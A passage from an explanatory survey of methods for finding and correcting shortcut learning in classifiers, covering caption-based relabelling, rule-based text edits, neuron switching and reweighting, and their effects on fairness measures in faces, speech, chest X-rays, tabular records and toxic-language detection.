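LBC needs a list of attributes that the classifier might be using. To get one, Zheng and colleagues write a short caption for every training image with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and accompanying text. A program then extracts the nouns and adjectives from the captions. For example, it takes "bird", "top" and "tree branch" from "a bird perched on top of a tree branch". LBC ignores words that occur fewer than ten times. Waterbirds yields 144 attributes, about four per image, and the captioning takes less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

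Each pair of a class $c$ and an attribute $a$ then receives a spuriousness score:

$$\gamma(a, c) = \tanh\left|\ln \frac{M_{c,a}}{M_{c,\bar{a}}}\right|.$$

Here $M_{c,a}$ is the classifier's accuracy on the training images of class $c$ whose captions mention $a$, and $M_{c,\bar{a}}$ is its accuracy on the other images of that class. If a classifier recognizes 95% of the waterbirds with "water" in the caption and 60% of the rest, the ratio is 1.58, its logarithm is 0.46, and the score is 0.43. Equal accuracies give a score of zero, and the score approaches 1 when one accuracy is far smaller than the other. An attribute that appears in all of a class's captions, or in none of them, also scores zero.

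Because the score uses an absolute value, an attribute can score highly whether it helps or misleads the classifier. In Waterbirds, the ten highest-scoring attributes for landbirds include "pool", "boat", "pond" and "beach". These words indicate a water background, which makes the classifier mistake landbirds for waterbirds. The list for waterbirds includes "forest", "tree" and "branch". LBC therefore found the background shortcut without anyone specifying it. The lists also contain words with no obvious connection to the background, such as "frisbee" and "photo".

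### From scores to new labels

LBC turns the scores into a new classification task:

1. Describe each image by a list of numbers, one per attribute. The number is the score for the image's class and that attribute if the caption mentions the attribute, and zero otherwise.
2. Group images with similar lists into clusters, usually three, using the standard KMeans algorithm.
3. Replace each image's label with the combination of its class and its cluster. Two classes and three clusters give six labels.
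4. Give the network a new final layer that predicts these labels, and train it on balanced batches.
5. Recompute the scores with the updated network after each epoch, and repeat from step 1.

After training, predicting any of a class's three labels counts as predicting that class. Zheng and colleagues expect a network trained this way to learn several ways to recognize the same class instead of depending on the most common one. They repeat the cycle because a classifier that stops relying on one shortcut may start relying on another.

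Within each class, a batch contains equally many images from every cluster. The share of the batch that goes to class $c$ is

$$\rho_c = \frac{\ln(\sigma_c + 1)}{\sum_{c'} \ln(\sigma_{c'} + 1)},$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes in that class. A class with more uneven clusters gets a larger share. Suppose the 3,682 landbirds in Waterbirds fall into clusters of 2,400, 900 and 382 images, and the 1,113 waterbirds into clusters of 700, 300 and 113. The standard deviations are then about 856 and 245, and the landbirds get 55% of each batch. The smallest cluster makes up 2.4% of the data but 15% of the batch. So LBC also reweights the training data, with clusters taking the place of groups.

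### Results and ablations

The next table shows LBC's results on data other than face photographs, with no group labels used for training or validation. LWBC is the committee method of Kim and colleagues.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | LWBC | LBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 66.4% | – | 87.3% |
| ImageNet-9, ordinary validation images | 90.8% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.6% |
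| NICO | 42.6% | 52.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement on Waterbirds is 21 points, or 15 if we compare LBC with the 72.6% that other papers report for ERM.

Some of the improvement on ImageNet-9 comes from the starting network, because LBC began with a network already trained on ImageNet, which includes ImageNet-9. When Zheng and colleagues trained the initial classifier from scratch, accuracy fell to 93.7% on ImageNet-9, slightly below LWBC, and to 39.7% on ImageNet-A, still above LWBC. Starting LBC from random parameters gave 46.4% on ImageNet-9 and 15.7% on ImageNet-A. The researchers attribute this to uninformative spuriousness scores, but such a network also has to learn to recognize the objects from scratch.

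The NICO result is large but less informative about diagnosing a biased classifier. Because the training set has only 2,840 images, Zheng and colleagues skipped the ERM stage and started from the ImageNet network. The first round of scores therefore came from a network that had not learned any bias from NICO.

In ablations on Waterbirds, balanced sampling contributed most, especially balancing the clusters within each class. The captions alone helped little, since a network that learned to predict the attributes as an additional task reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.7%, about 5 points above ERM. Three clusters usually worked well, but using more than ten lowered accuracy.

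The score's formula also affects worst-group accuracy, which was 87.3% with the full formula and 79.2% without the absolute value. Using only the absolute difference between the two accuracies gave 85.0%, so a simpler score keeps most of the benefit.

To choose a checkpoint without group labels, LBC reuses the attributes from the captions. For each attribute, it computes the accuracy on the validation images whose captions mention it. It then averages these accuracies, so an attribute found in 20 images counts as much as one found in 2,000. Zheng and colleagues call this average the pseudo unbiased validation accuracy. On Waterbirds, LBC's worst-group accuracy was only 0.8 points lower with this measure than with true group labels, whereas JTT's fell from 86.7% to 62.5% without the labels. For ImageNet-9, the researchers used ordinary validation accuracy instead.

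The measure does not separate the classes. Images whose captions mention "beach" include both landbirds and waterbirds, so the average can hide a failure on the rarer kind. This is less of a risk on Waterbirds, because half of each class in the validation set appears over water and half over land. The measure would be less sensitive on a validation set as biased as the training data.

### What captions miss

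LBC can only score attributes that appear in the captions. Zheng and colleagues note that captions rarely describe size or orientation, so they randomly crop and flip the training images to deal with these attributes. Their captions are also limited to 16 tokens (words or parts of words), so a subtle attribute is unlikely to appear.

The choice of captioning model mainly affects the more specific keywords. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) compared five models and found that all captured major keywords such as "man", "forest" and "beach", but differed on more specific ones such as "rainforest" and "lake". Combining several models can therefore yield more keywords.

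A captioning model can also mention an attribute unreliably. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, address this problem for image search, where they check whether an attribute is more common among the top results than in the whole collection. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a caption mentions an attribute that is present, and $\beta$ the probability that it mentions one that is absent. The observed difference in frequency is, on average,

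$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

As long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the difference shrinks but keeps its direction.

The same reasoning applies to LBC's score. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 95% and 60%, suppose half of the waterbirds are over water. If captions mention water for 60% of the birds over water and wrongly mention it for 10% of the others, the measured accuracies are 90% and 71%. The score then falls from 0.43 to 0.24, so noisy captions make a shortcut look weaker but do not hide it.

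Both calculations assume that caption errors are unrelated to what is being compared, and this assumption can fail. In ImageNet-9, "cat" is one of the ten highest-scoring attributes for the cat class, and "bird" is one of the ten for the bird class. These words name the classes themselves, so they aren't shortcuts. More likely, photographs in which the captioning model fails to detect the cat are also hard for the classifier. The score measures an association between a word and accuracy, and image difficulty can produce that association without any shortcut.

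The words can also describe the images incorrectly. In CelebA, the captioning model wrote "christmas tree" for some portraits with red backgrounds and "phone" for people holding a hand to their face. LBC can still use such words because the images they select have something in common. But a developer who reads the list to learn what is wrong with the classifier could draw the wrong conclusion.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, look for shortcuts without describing them in words. They train an image generator that breaks each picture into learned concepts, fit a simple classifier to these concepts, and treat the concepts that most influence its predictions as the likely shortcuts. A concept that describes the target itself could also rank highly, so they have to assume that the shortcut influences the classifier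 more than the target does.

### Testing a shortcut by editing the text

The best way to find out whether a classifier uses a cue is to remove the cue and see if the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, do this for text in four steps:

1. A large language model reads 5,000 training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that might serve as shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a true-or-false rule in code, for instance that the second sentence contains a negation.
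2. Statistical tests keep the rules that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A further test keeps the rules that seem to mislead the classifier, meaning that it predicts the associated label too often when the rule is true but the label is wrong.
4. Another language model rewrites texts so that the rule becomes false while the correct answer stays the same. If the probability of the associated label drops clearly, the classifier was using the pattern.

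Ravuru and Srivastava applied the procedure to BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, after training both on MultiNLI. The statistical tests selected ten patterns, including the familiar shortcuts of word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten, but RoBERTa on only six. Neither model relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten.

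In a test on film reviews, many words were strongly associated with positive or negative reviews, but none of the 13 patterns that the researchers could test was a shortcut. When the language model removed such a word but kept the sentiment, predictions changed by less than one percentage point on average. The association is legitimate because these words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect.

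The confirmed rules can replace group labels in a correction method. Ravuru and Srivastava used them in a product of experts with additional example weights, which raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0% (standard deviation 4.4 points). Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell by at most 1.2 points.

UNMASK assumes that a short rule can express the shortcut, so it cannot detect a bias in topic or style that no such rule captures. On CivilComments, annotators had marked eight identities, and UNMASK's rules recovered all but "male" and "female". The edits can also change the correct answer. In a check of 100 rewritten texts, they preserved it in 94. When a text matched several rules, the language model removed all the patterns together, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of any one of them.

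### Signals inside the network

Three other methods work directly with a classifier's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its final layer. They can find a shortcut that no caption or rule describes, because they do not produce a list of named attributes.

**NeuronTune** looks for individual features, or neurons, that are more active when the classifier is wrong. For each class $y$ and neuron $i$, Zheng and colleagues compute

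$$\delta_i^y = \text{median activation on misclassified examples} - \text{median activation on correctly classified examples}.$$

Waterbirds in front of trees are often misclassified, so a neuron that responds to trees may have a median activation of, for example, 0.8 on misclassified waterbirds and 0.2 on correctly classified ones. Because this difference is positive, NeuronTune sets the neuron's output to zero for all classes. It then retrains the final layer on the same number of examples from each class. To choose a checkpoint, it adds up the absolute values of all the differences and prefers a high total.

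On Waterbirds, NeuronTune raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 92.2%. Retraining the final layer with balanced classes but without switching off any neurons gave 82.7%, so switching off neurons accounts for about half of the improvement. Switching them off completely seems necessary. On CelebA, reducing their output to 20% brought no improvement, probably because the final layer can compensate with larger weights.

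NeuronTune needs examples that the classifier has not memorized. When Zheng and colleagues selected the neurons using the training data instead of the validation data, worst-group accuracy fell to 78.0% on Waterbirds and from 72.1% to 42.0% on MultiNLI. The method also assumes that errors come mainly from shortcuts. If most of the misclassified landbirds had long beaks like waterbirds, a neuron that responds to long beaks would also have a positive difference, and NeuronTune would switch off a feature that helps recognize waterbirds.

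**Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF)**, from *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), computes the average features of each class, called its centroid, and finds examples that lie closer to another class's centroid than to their own. If most circles in a dataset are red and most stars are purple, a purple circle may lie closer to the stars' centroid. NSF treats such examples as the minority within their class. It averages the minority's mean and the majority's mean with equal weight, which cancels out the colour. It then learns to rescale the features so that all examples of the class move towards this neutral point. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal numbers of minority and majority examples.

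A simple model shows when the distances identify the right examples. Suppose the target feature has size 1, the shortcut feature has size $B$, and the shortcut is correct for a share $\rho$ of each class. Li and colleagues prove a condition for separating the two groups exactly, which simplifies to

$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1.$$

$B$ only has to exceed 1.05 if the shortcut is correct for 95% of the examples, but it has to exceed 2.24 if the shortcut is correct for 60%. NSF therefore depends on the shortcut feature being stronger than the target feature, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not work for weaker biases.

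On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that a classifier must sort into ill and not ill, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 31.2% to 70.2%, close to the 74.5% that Group DRO achieved with group labels. It also lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.9%. Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions suggest that the ERM classifier had relied on medical devices visible in the X-rays.

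**CHORD** combines the same distance rule with other networks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, argue that a shortcut that is hard to distinguish in one network's features may stand out in another's. CHORD runs the same examples through several networks trained on other data or for other purposes, and uses each network to identify a candidate minority within each class. It then tests every candidate minority in the features of the classifier to be corrected. It rescales these features to remove the difference between the candidate minority and the rest, and keeps the minority examples that move back to the centroid of their own class. CHORD then retrains the last layer, using examples with more support from the different networks more often.

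CHORD's worst-group accuracy averaged 84.5% over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, compared with 82.0% for NSF. When Li and colleagues replaced the other networks' proposals with random ones on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%, so these proposals do carry information. On the same dataset, a language model that proposed minorities from image captions added 1.5 points to what the classifier's own features achieved.

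However, the other networks cannot flag examples on their own, because CHORD only keeps examples that also lie closer to the wrong centroid in the original classifier's features. It therefore still misses any bias that does not show up in those features. CHORD also only rescales these features, which assumes that the classifier has learned enough about the real target. In specialized fields, suitable additional networks may not exist.

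The following table compares worst-group accuracy on two of the datasets.

| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 72.1% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 73.1% |
| CHORD | 93.1% | 75.3% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 91.4% | 77.7% |

The Waterbirds results are less impressive than they look because all three methods use the validation images to find or correct the shortcut, and the two backgrounds are equally common within each class of that set. The methods use no group labels, but they benefit from data that someone balanced with knowledge of the groups. CHORD even computes its centroids on these images. The balance also makes $\rho$ one half, so the condition for NSF's distance rule cannot hold, and the theory does not explain why the rule works on this set.

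CelebA is a fairer test in this respect, because blond men are about as rare in its validation set as in its training set. Zheng and colleagues got 83.1% worst-group accuracy there with NeuronTune, compared with 53.9% from class balancing alone. NeuronTune's signal is therefore useful even without a balanced validation set.

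## Do these methods make predictions fairer to people?

Most of the results so far concern digits, birds and pairs of sentences. Whether these methods make predictions about people fairer depends partly on the measure, because worst-group accuracy can improve while the equalized odds gap does not.

### Hair colour and makeup in CelebA

An ordinary classifier recognizes fewer than half of the blond men in CelebA. The next table compares it with LfF, JTT, the committee method LWBC, the relabelling method LBC, and Group DRO. Kim and colleagues produced the LWBC result, and Zheng and colleagues list the other figures. "Tuning" means that researchers used group labels for validation images to choose settings or checkpoints. ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 are image networks with 50 and 18 layers.

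| Method | Network | Group labels used for | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Upper limit on equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ResNet-50 | – | 95.5% | 45.7% | 54.3 points |
| LfF | ResNet-50 | Tuning | 85.1% | 78.0% | 22.0 points |
| JTT | ResNet-50 | Tuning | 88.0% | 81.1% | 18.9 points |
| LWBC | ResNet-18 | Tuning | – | 85.5% | 14.5 points |
| LBC | ResNet-50 | Tuning | 92.4% | 87.4% | 12.6 points |
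| Group DRO | ResNet-50 | Training and tuning | 92.9% | 88.9% | 11.1 points |

A high worst-group accuracy guarantees a fairly small equalized odds gap, shown in the last column. The gap compares men and women with the same hair colour, so each of its two differences is between two group accuracies. If the worst group has accuracy $w$, all four accuracies lie between $w$ and 100%, so no two can differ by more than $100\% - w$.

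The 78.0% for LfF on CelebA is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues give the same figure for LfF on Waterbirds, which may be a copying error, and Kim and colleagues list only 70.6% for CelebA. They also list an "unbiased" accuracy of 95.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for ERM. Unbiased accuracy is the mean of the four group accuracies, so it cannot exceed 86.8% when one group is that low, and the 95.6% must be the ordinary average.

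None of these papers reports an equalized odds gap, but another set of results makes it possible to estimate one. Kim and colleagues give accuracy on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, with each class counted equally. For hair colour, the difference between the two is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}}) + (\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{women}} - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{men}})\big],$$

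where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. This equals the average version of the equalized odds gap if both rates are higher for women, and otherwise understates it. The next table applies the formula to hair colour and to a second task, detecting heavy makeup. All the networks are ResNet-18, and the ERM, LfF and Group DRO figures come from Nam and colleagues.

| Method | Hair colour, aligned | Hair colour, conflicting | Difference | Makeup, aligned | Makeup, conflicting | Difference |
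|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.98% | 52.52% | 35.5 points | 90.25% | 33.75% | 56.5 points |
| LfF | 87.24% | 81.24% | 6.0 points | 86.92% | 45.48% | 41.4 points |
| LWBC | 90.57% | 87.22% | 3.4 points | 86.42% | 51.28% | 35.1 points |
| Group DRO | 87.46% | 83.40% | 4.1 points | 79.52% | 50.24% | 29.3 points |

For hair colour, both methods remove most of the difference between men and women, and LfF loses less than a point on the aligned images. The makeup task is much harder. After correction with LfF, the classifier still misclassifies more than half of the combined images of men with heavy makeup and women without it. Even Group DRO, which uses the gender labels, reaches only 50% on these images. LWBC's result on them is unstable, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

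The gains on hair colour also depend on the training data. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* draws three training sets from CelebA, each with equal numbers of blond men and non-blond women as the conflicting examples. It compares the test accuracy of ResNet-18 under ordinary training, LfF, and two methods (PGD and its own LW) that compute fixed weights from a biased model.

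| Conflicting share | Conflicting images | ERM | LfF | PGD | LW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 77.43% | 77.81% | 78.07% | 87.54% |
| 1% | 400 | 80.58% | 85.54% | 79.26% | 86.38% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 86.35% | 80.22% | 83.47% | 87.43% |

PGD did worse than ordinary training at 1% and 5%, and LfF did so at 5%. (The paper's text suggests that LfF also did worse at 1%, but its figures show a gain of 5 points.) Ordinary training improved steadily with more conflicting images, while LfF became less accurate between 1% and 5%. The researchers tuned the learning rate for every method but mostly kept the published defaults for LfF's and PGD's other settings, so better tuning might have prevented the losses. They also found that both methods were sensitive to these settings on CelebA. With 1,000 conflicting images, there was little room to improve on ordinary training, since even LW was only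 1 point better.

### Why a better worst group can come with a wider gap

Worst-group accuracy limits the equalized odds gap but does not determine it. Suppose a classifier screens job applications from 1,000 men, 500 of them qualified, and 1,000 women, 200 of them qualified. The next table shows four invented versions of this classifier. The table includes demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in each demographic group, whatever the true outcomes.

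| Classifier | Qualified men accepted | Qualified women accepted | Unqualified accepted (both) | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap | All men accepted | All women accepted | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 5 points | 32.5% | 18% | 14.5 points |
| Corrected | 90% | 70% | 10% | 70% | 20 points | 50% | 22% | 28 points |
| Stricter with men | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0 points | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
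| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 points | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

The corrected classifier treats no group worse than the original does, and it accepts 40 more qualified women. Both gaps between men and women still widen because qualified men gain even more. The equalized odds gap grows from 5 to 20 points, even though its upper limit falls from 50 to 30. Applying a stricter standard to men closes that gap but doesn't help any women.

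The perfect classifier has the widest demographic parity gap, because more of the men are qualified. If the records of who is qualified are accurate, demographic parity and accuracy conflict here. If the records understate how many women are qualified, the classifier gets perfect scores only by reproducing this error.

### Emotions in men's and women's voices

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured these gaps directly for systems that recognize emotions in speech. One utterance can express several emotions, so these systems make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each. The researchers used two datasets, MSP-Podcast (324 hours of podcast speech) and CREMA-D (7,442 recordings by 91 actors). They trained small classifiers on the outputs of two large speech networks, WavLM and XLSR.

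The researchers created a bias by exaggerating the gender imbalance within each emotion in the training data. At a ratio of 1:20, the podcast training data contain 3,357 angry utterances by men and 167 by women, but only 102 sad utterances by men and 2,051 by women. The test data kept their original mixture. As the ratio moved from 1:1 to 1:40, the gap in true-positive rates between men and women grew from 8 to 21 points on the podcasts and from 10 to 31 points on the actors' recordings. The F1 score, an overall performance measure that combines precision and recall, barely changed on the podcasts (from 0.41 to 0.42), so anyone checking only that score would have missed the growing gap.

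Lin and colleagues then compared 13 correction methods at a ratio of 1:20. Five worked without gender labels, including LfF and a version of BLIND, which Orgad and Belinkov proposed in 2023. BLIND trains a second model, the success detector, to predict whether the main model will get an example right. If the predicted chance of success, $s$, is high, the main model may be relying on a shortcut, so the example counts less. Its weight is $(1 - s)^{0.7}$, which is 0.20 when $s = 0.9$ and 0.93 when $s = 0.1$. Because emotion recognition has several correct answers per utterance, the researchers trained the detector to predict the share of emotions that the main model would get right.

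The next table compares ordinary training with six of these methods, using WavLM. All gaps are in percentage points and combine the differences for the individual emotions.

| Method | Gender labels | Podcasts: F1 | TPR gap | FPR gap | Parity gap | Actors: F1 | TPR gap | FPR gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 0.43 | 19 | 16 | 12 | 0.65 | 28 | 13 | 10 |
| LfF | No | 0.42 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 0.66 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
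| BLIND | No | 0.42 | 20 | 16 | 13 | 0.64 | 24 | 11 | 9 |
| Low-variance regularization | No | 0.43 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 0.64 | 21 | 9 | 8 |
| Weighting by gender | Yes | 0.37 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0.65 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 0.42 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 0.63 | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 0.39 | 52 | 29 | 3 | 0.64 | 64 | 19 | 4 |

LfF narrowed the gaps by at most 1 point. Lin and colleagues say it was consistently better than ordinary training on every fairness measure, but several values are identical for the two methods to two decimal places. With XLSR, LfF narrowed the gaps more on the podcasts. The true-positive gap fell from 18 to 14 points and the false-positive gap from 14 to 10, while F1 fell from 0.41 to 0.39. LfF again changed almost nothing on the actors' recordings.

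Low-variance regularization, which pulls examples of the same emotion together in the network's features and uses no biased model, did somewhat better with WavLM, but with XLSR it widened the true-positive gap on the podcasts from 18 to 25 points. Giving more weight to the underrepresented gender was much more effective, though it lowered F1 on the podcasts by 0.06.

Adversarial training improved one measure of fairness but worsened another. A second network is trained to infer the speaker's gender from the features, and the emotion recognizer is trained to prevent this. On the podcasts, the demographic parity gap fell from 12 points to 3, but the true-positive gap rose from 19 to 52. The system predicted emotions about equally often for men and women, but it recognized the emotions they expressed at very different rates. Lin and colleagues suspect that removing gender information also disrupted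 what the model had learned about which emotions tend to occur together.

### Chest X-rays and heart disease

Medical images offer clearer examples of shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, and a drain is easier to see on an X-ray than the condition itself. A classifier that relies on drains will miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, assembled seven tests from four datasets and proposed their own method, Ada-ABC. Its biased model, the council, is a network with between 2 and 128 final layers. Each of these trains on its own random subset of the data with GCE, the loss that LfF uses for its biased model, and the council averages their predictions. The debiased model trains alongside it with the loss

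$$-\,p \log \tilde{p} \;-\; \lambda\,(1-p)\log\!\big[\tilde{p}\,(1-p) + p\,(1-\tilde{p})\big],$$

where $p$ and $\tilde{p}$ are the probabilities that the council and the debiased model assign to the correct class. The first term rewards agreement with the council where it is right, and the second rewards disagreement where it is wrong.

This loss is similar to ordinary reweighting. If the council is confident and right ($p = 1$), the loss is the cross entropy, $-\log \tilde{p}$. If it is confident and wrong ($p = 0$), the loss is $\lambda$ times the cross entropy. With a perfectly biased and confident council, Ada-ABC thus counts each conflicting example $\lambda$ times. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 100, 10 and 5 for three training sets in which the ideal weights would be 100, 20 and 10.

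Luo and colleagues prove that, with such a council, a classifier that ignores the bias attribute has the lowest loss. But the proof uses $\lambda = 1$, where the loss is ordinary cross entropy, so it cannot explain an advantage over ERM.

If the council is less certain, for example with $p = 0.9$ on an aligned image, then at $\lambda = 100$ the loss is lowest when the debiased model gives the correct class a probability of only 9%. The method therefore needs a council that is almost completely confident on the aligned images, and GCE encourages this confidence.

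These tests measure the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The next table gives the AUC over all test images, in percent. Only Group DRO was trained with bias labels.

| Condition and bias attribute | ERM | LfF | JTT | Ada-ABC | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, source of the image (99% aligned) | 59.21 | 71.86 | 64.37 | 77.99 | 79.71 |
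| Pneumonia, source of the image (95% aligned) | 67.11 | 78.28 | 71.79 | 79.12 | 79.80 |
| Pneumonia, source of the image (90% aligned) | 69.84 | 78.26 | 76.25 | 80.07 | 80.23 |
| Pneumothorax, gender (first set) | 83.75 | 83.46 | 83.16 | 83.59 | 84.93 |
| Pneumothorax, gender (second set) | 82.93 | 83.19 | 85.20 | 85.44 | 84.42 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 81.39 | 79.79 | 80.25 | 82.61 | 82.60 |
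| Heart disease within a year, age | 72.43 | 61.79 | 71.34 | 74.15 | 62.05 |

The gains are largest when the shortcut is the source of the image. Most of the pneumonia cases came from one collection of X-rays and most of the healthy cases from another. When 99% of the training images followed this pattern, the ordinary classifier's AUC on images that broke it was 4.93%, so it ranked about 95% of the pairs of pneumonia and healthy images in the wrong order. LfF raised the AUC to 64.38% and Ada-ABC to 81.20%.

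When the bias attribute was gender, there was much less room for improvement. In each of the two training sets, 800 of the 900 patients with pneumothorax had one gender, and 800 of the 900 healthy patients had the other. The second set reversed the genders. LfF changed the overall AUC by 0.3 points in either direction. Ada-ABC made no difference on the first set and added 2.5 points on the second.

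The aligned images combine ill patients of one gender with healthy patients of the other, and the conflicting images do the reverse, so these figures do not measure how well the classifier works for women or for men. The AUC on conflicting images measures how well the classifier ranks, for example, ill women above healthy men. Ada-ABC improved it from 77.21% to 78.51% on the first set and from 76.13% to 81.88% on the second, while Group DRO reached 83.96% and 85.14%. A hospital would also need the error rates for each gender at the threshold it uses, and the study does not report them.

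Age is a questionable bias attribute for heart disease. In the training data, 8.7% of the patients over 60 developed the disease within a year, compared with 2.4% of the younger ones, so age gives a classifier real information about risk. LfF raised the AUC on conflicting images from 34.52% to 62.07% but lowered it on aligned images from 87.02% to 71.73%, and its overall result was more than 10 points below ordinary training.

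Ada-ABC had the highest overall AUC on average, but it needed extensive tuning, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.1 to 300 across the seven tests. For pneumonia source and gender, the researchers used validation sets with equal numbers from all four groups to choose among models. Building such sets requires bias labels.

### Upweighting without a biased model

Tables of personal records are the traditional data of fairness research. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, use such data to test a method that has no biased model. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains two models in alternation. The learner makes the predictions, and the adversary gives a score $f(x_i, y_i)$ between 0 and 1 to each example, based on its features and its label. The score becomes a weight in the learner's loss:

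$$w_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x_j, y_j)}.$$

The learner is trained to minimize the weighted loss, and the adversary is trained to maximize it by shifting weight to examples on which the learner does badly. Every example has a weight of at least 1, and the average weight is 2.

The adversary is deliberately simple: in the experiments, it was a linear model. It could therefore raise the weights of whole regions of the data, such as people with a certain combination of education, working hours and recorded income, but not single out individual mistakes. JTT's error set, by contrast, can include isolated cases with a wrong label.

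Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on the datasets Adult (predicting who has a high income), LSAC (law school admission) and COMPAS (which defendants will reoffend). They removed race and sex from the data and chose all settings by overall AUC, so neither training nor tuning used group labels. They compared ARL with Min-Diff, which uses group labels to reduce the difference in false-positive rates between groups. The next table gives the AUC, in percent, over all the test data and for the demographic group with the lowest AUC.

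| Dataset | ERM, overall | ARL, overall | Min-Diff, overall | ERM, lowest group | ARL, lowest group | Min-Diff, lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89.8 | 90.7 | 84.7 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 83.5 |
| LSAC | 81.3 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 80.5 |
| COMPAS | 74.8 | 74.3 | 73.0 | 67.4 | 65.8 | 64.5 |

ARL raised the lowest AUC of any group by about 1 point on Adult and LSAC without lowering overall performance, but on COMPAS it fell by 1.6 points. The smallest demographic group in Adult gained more, with its AUC rising from 87.5% to 94.2%.

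As intended, Min-Diff left only a small difference in false-positive rates between the sexes, at most 5 points. But the worst-off group had a lower AUC than under ordinary training on two of the three datasets. This resembles the invented screening classifier that became stricter with men. Lahoti and colleagues think narrowing such gaps is the wrong goal for uses such as healthcare, where making predictions worse for one group doesn't help another.

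Some of ARL's benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between the two income classes and has little to do with demographic groups. Only 23% of the people in Adult have a high income, and ARL gave high weights to all of them, even those the learner already classified correctly. JTT corrected a similar imbalance for the rare waterbirds.

ARL can help a group only if the remaining data reveal who belongs to it. The researchers tested this by training a linear model to predict race and sex from the other features and the label. It identified race correctly for 90% of the people in Adult and 94% in LSAC, but only 61% in COMPAS. They attribute the poor result on COMPAS partly to this and partly to unreliable labels. However, high accuracy may not show that the other data reveal race, because always guessing the most common race would also be accurate if one race makes up most of a dataset.

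### Toxic language and dialect

Unreliable labels are a particular problem in detecting toxic language, because people disagree about what is toxic and may judge the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou et al., 2021) studied 86,000 English tweets that annotators had marked as toxic or not without seeing who wrote them. Tweets in African American English were more likely to be labeled toxic. Classifiers trained on such data flag harmless tweets in this dialect too often.

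The researchers applied two kinds of correction to RoBERTa. One was the learned-mixin method of Clark and colleagues, with a biased model that received only the estimated dialect of each tweet. The other discarded two-thirds of the training data. One version kept only the hard examples, those for which the model gave the labeled class a low probability during training. This is an extreme form of error-based weighting, with a weight of 1 for the hard examples and 0 for the rest.

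They measured false positives among tweets in African American English. They also measured how often each model flagged tweets by Black and white authors, using a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their own race. The tweets in this second set have no toxicity labels, so the comparison tests demographic parity and assumes that Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often.

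| Training | F1 | False positives, African American English | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
| Learned-mixin with dialect | 92.3% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 points |
| Hard examples only | 92.6% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled data | 91.6% | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

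Training only on hard examples reduced false positives by about 3 points, but the model flagged fewer tweets by both groups of authors, so the difference between the groups stayed the same. Learned-mixin had little effect on either measure.

Another experiment targeted swear words, which people often use without hostility. Learned-mixin, using a biased model that counted these words, reduced the false positive rate on tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%. But overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and the false positive rate on tweets that mention a minority identity in neutral terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. Correcting for swear words seems to have made the model rely more on mentions of identity, which is at least as unfair.

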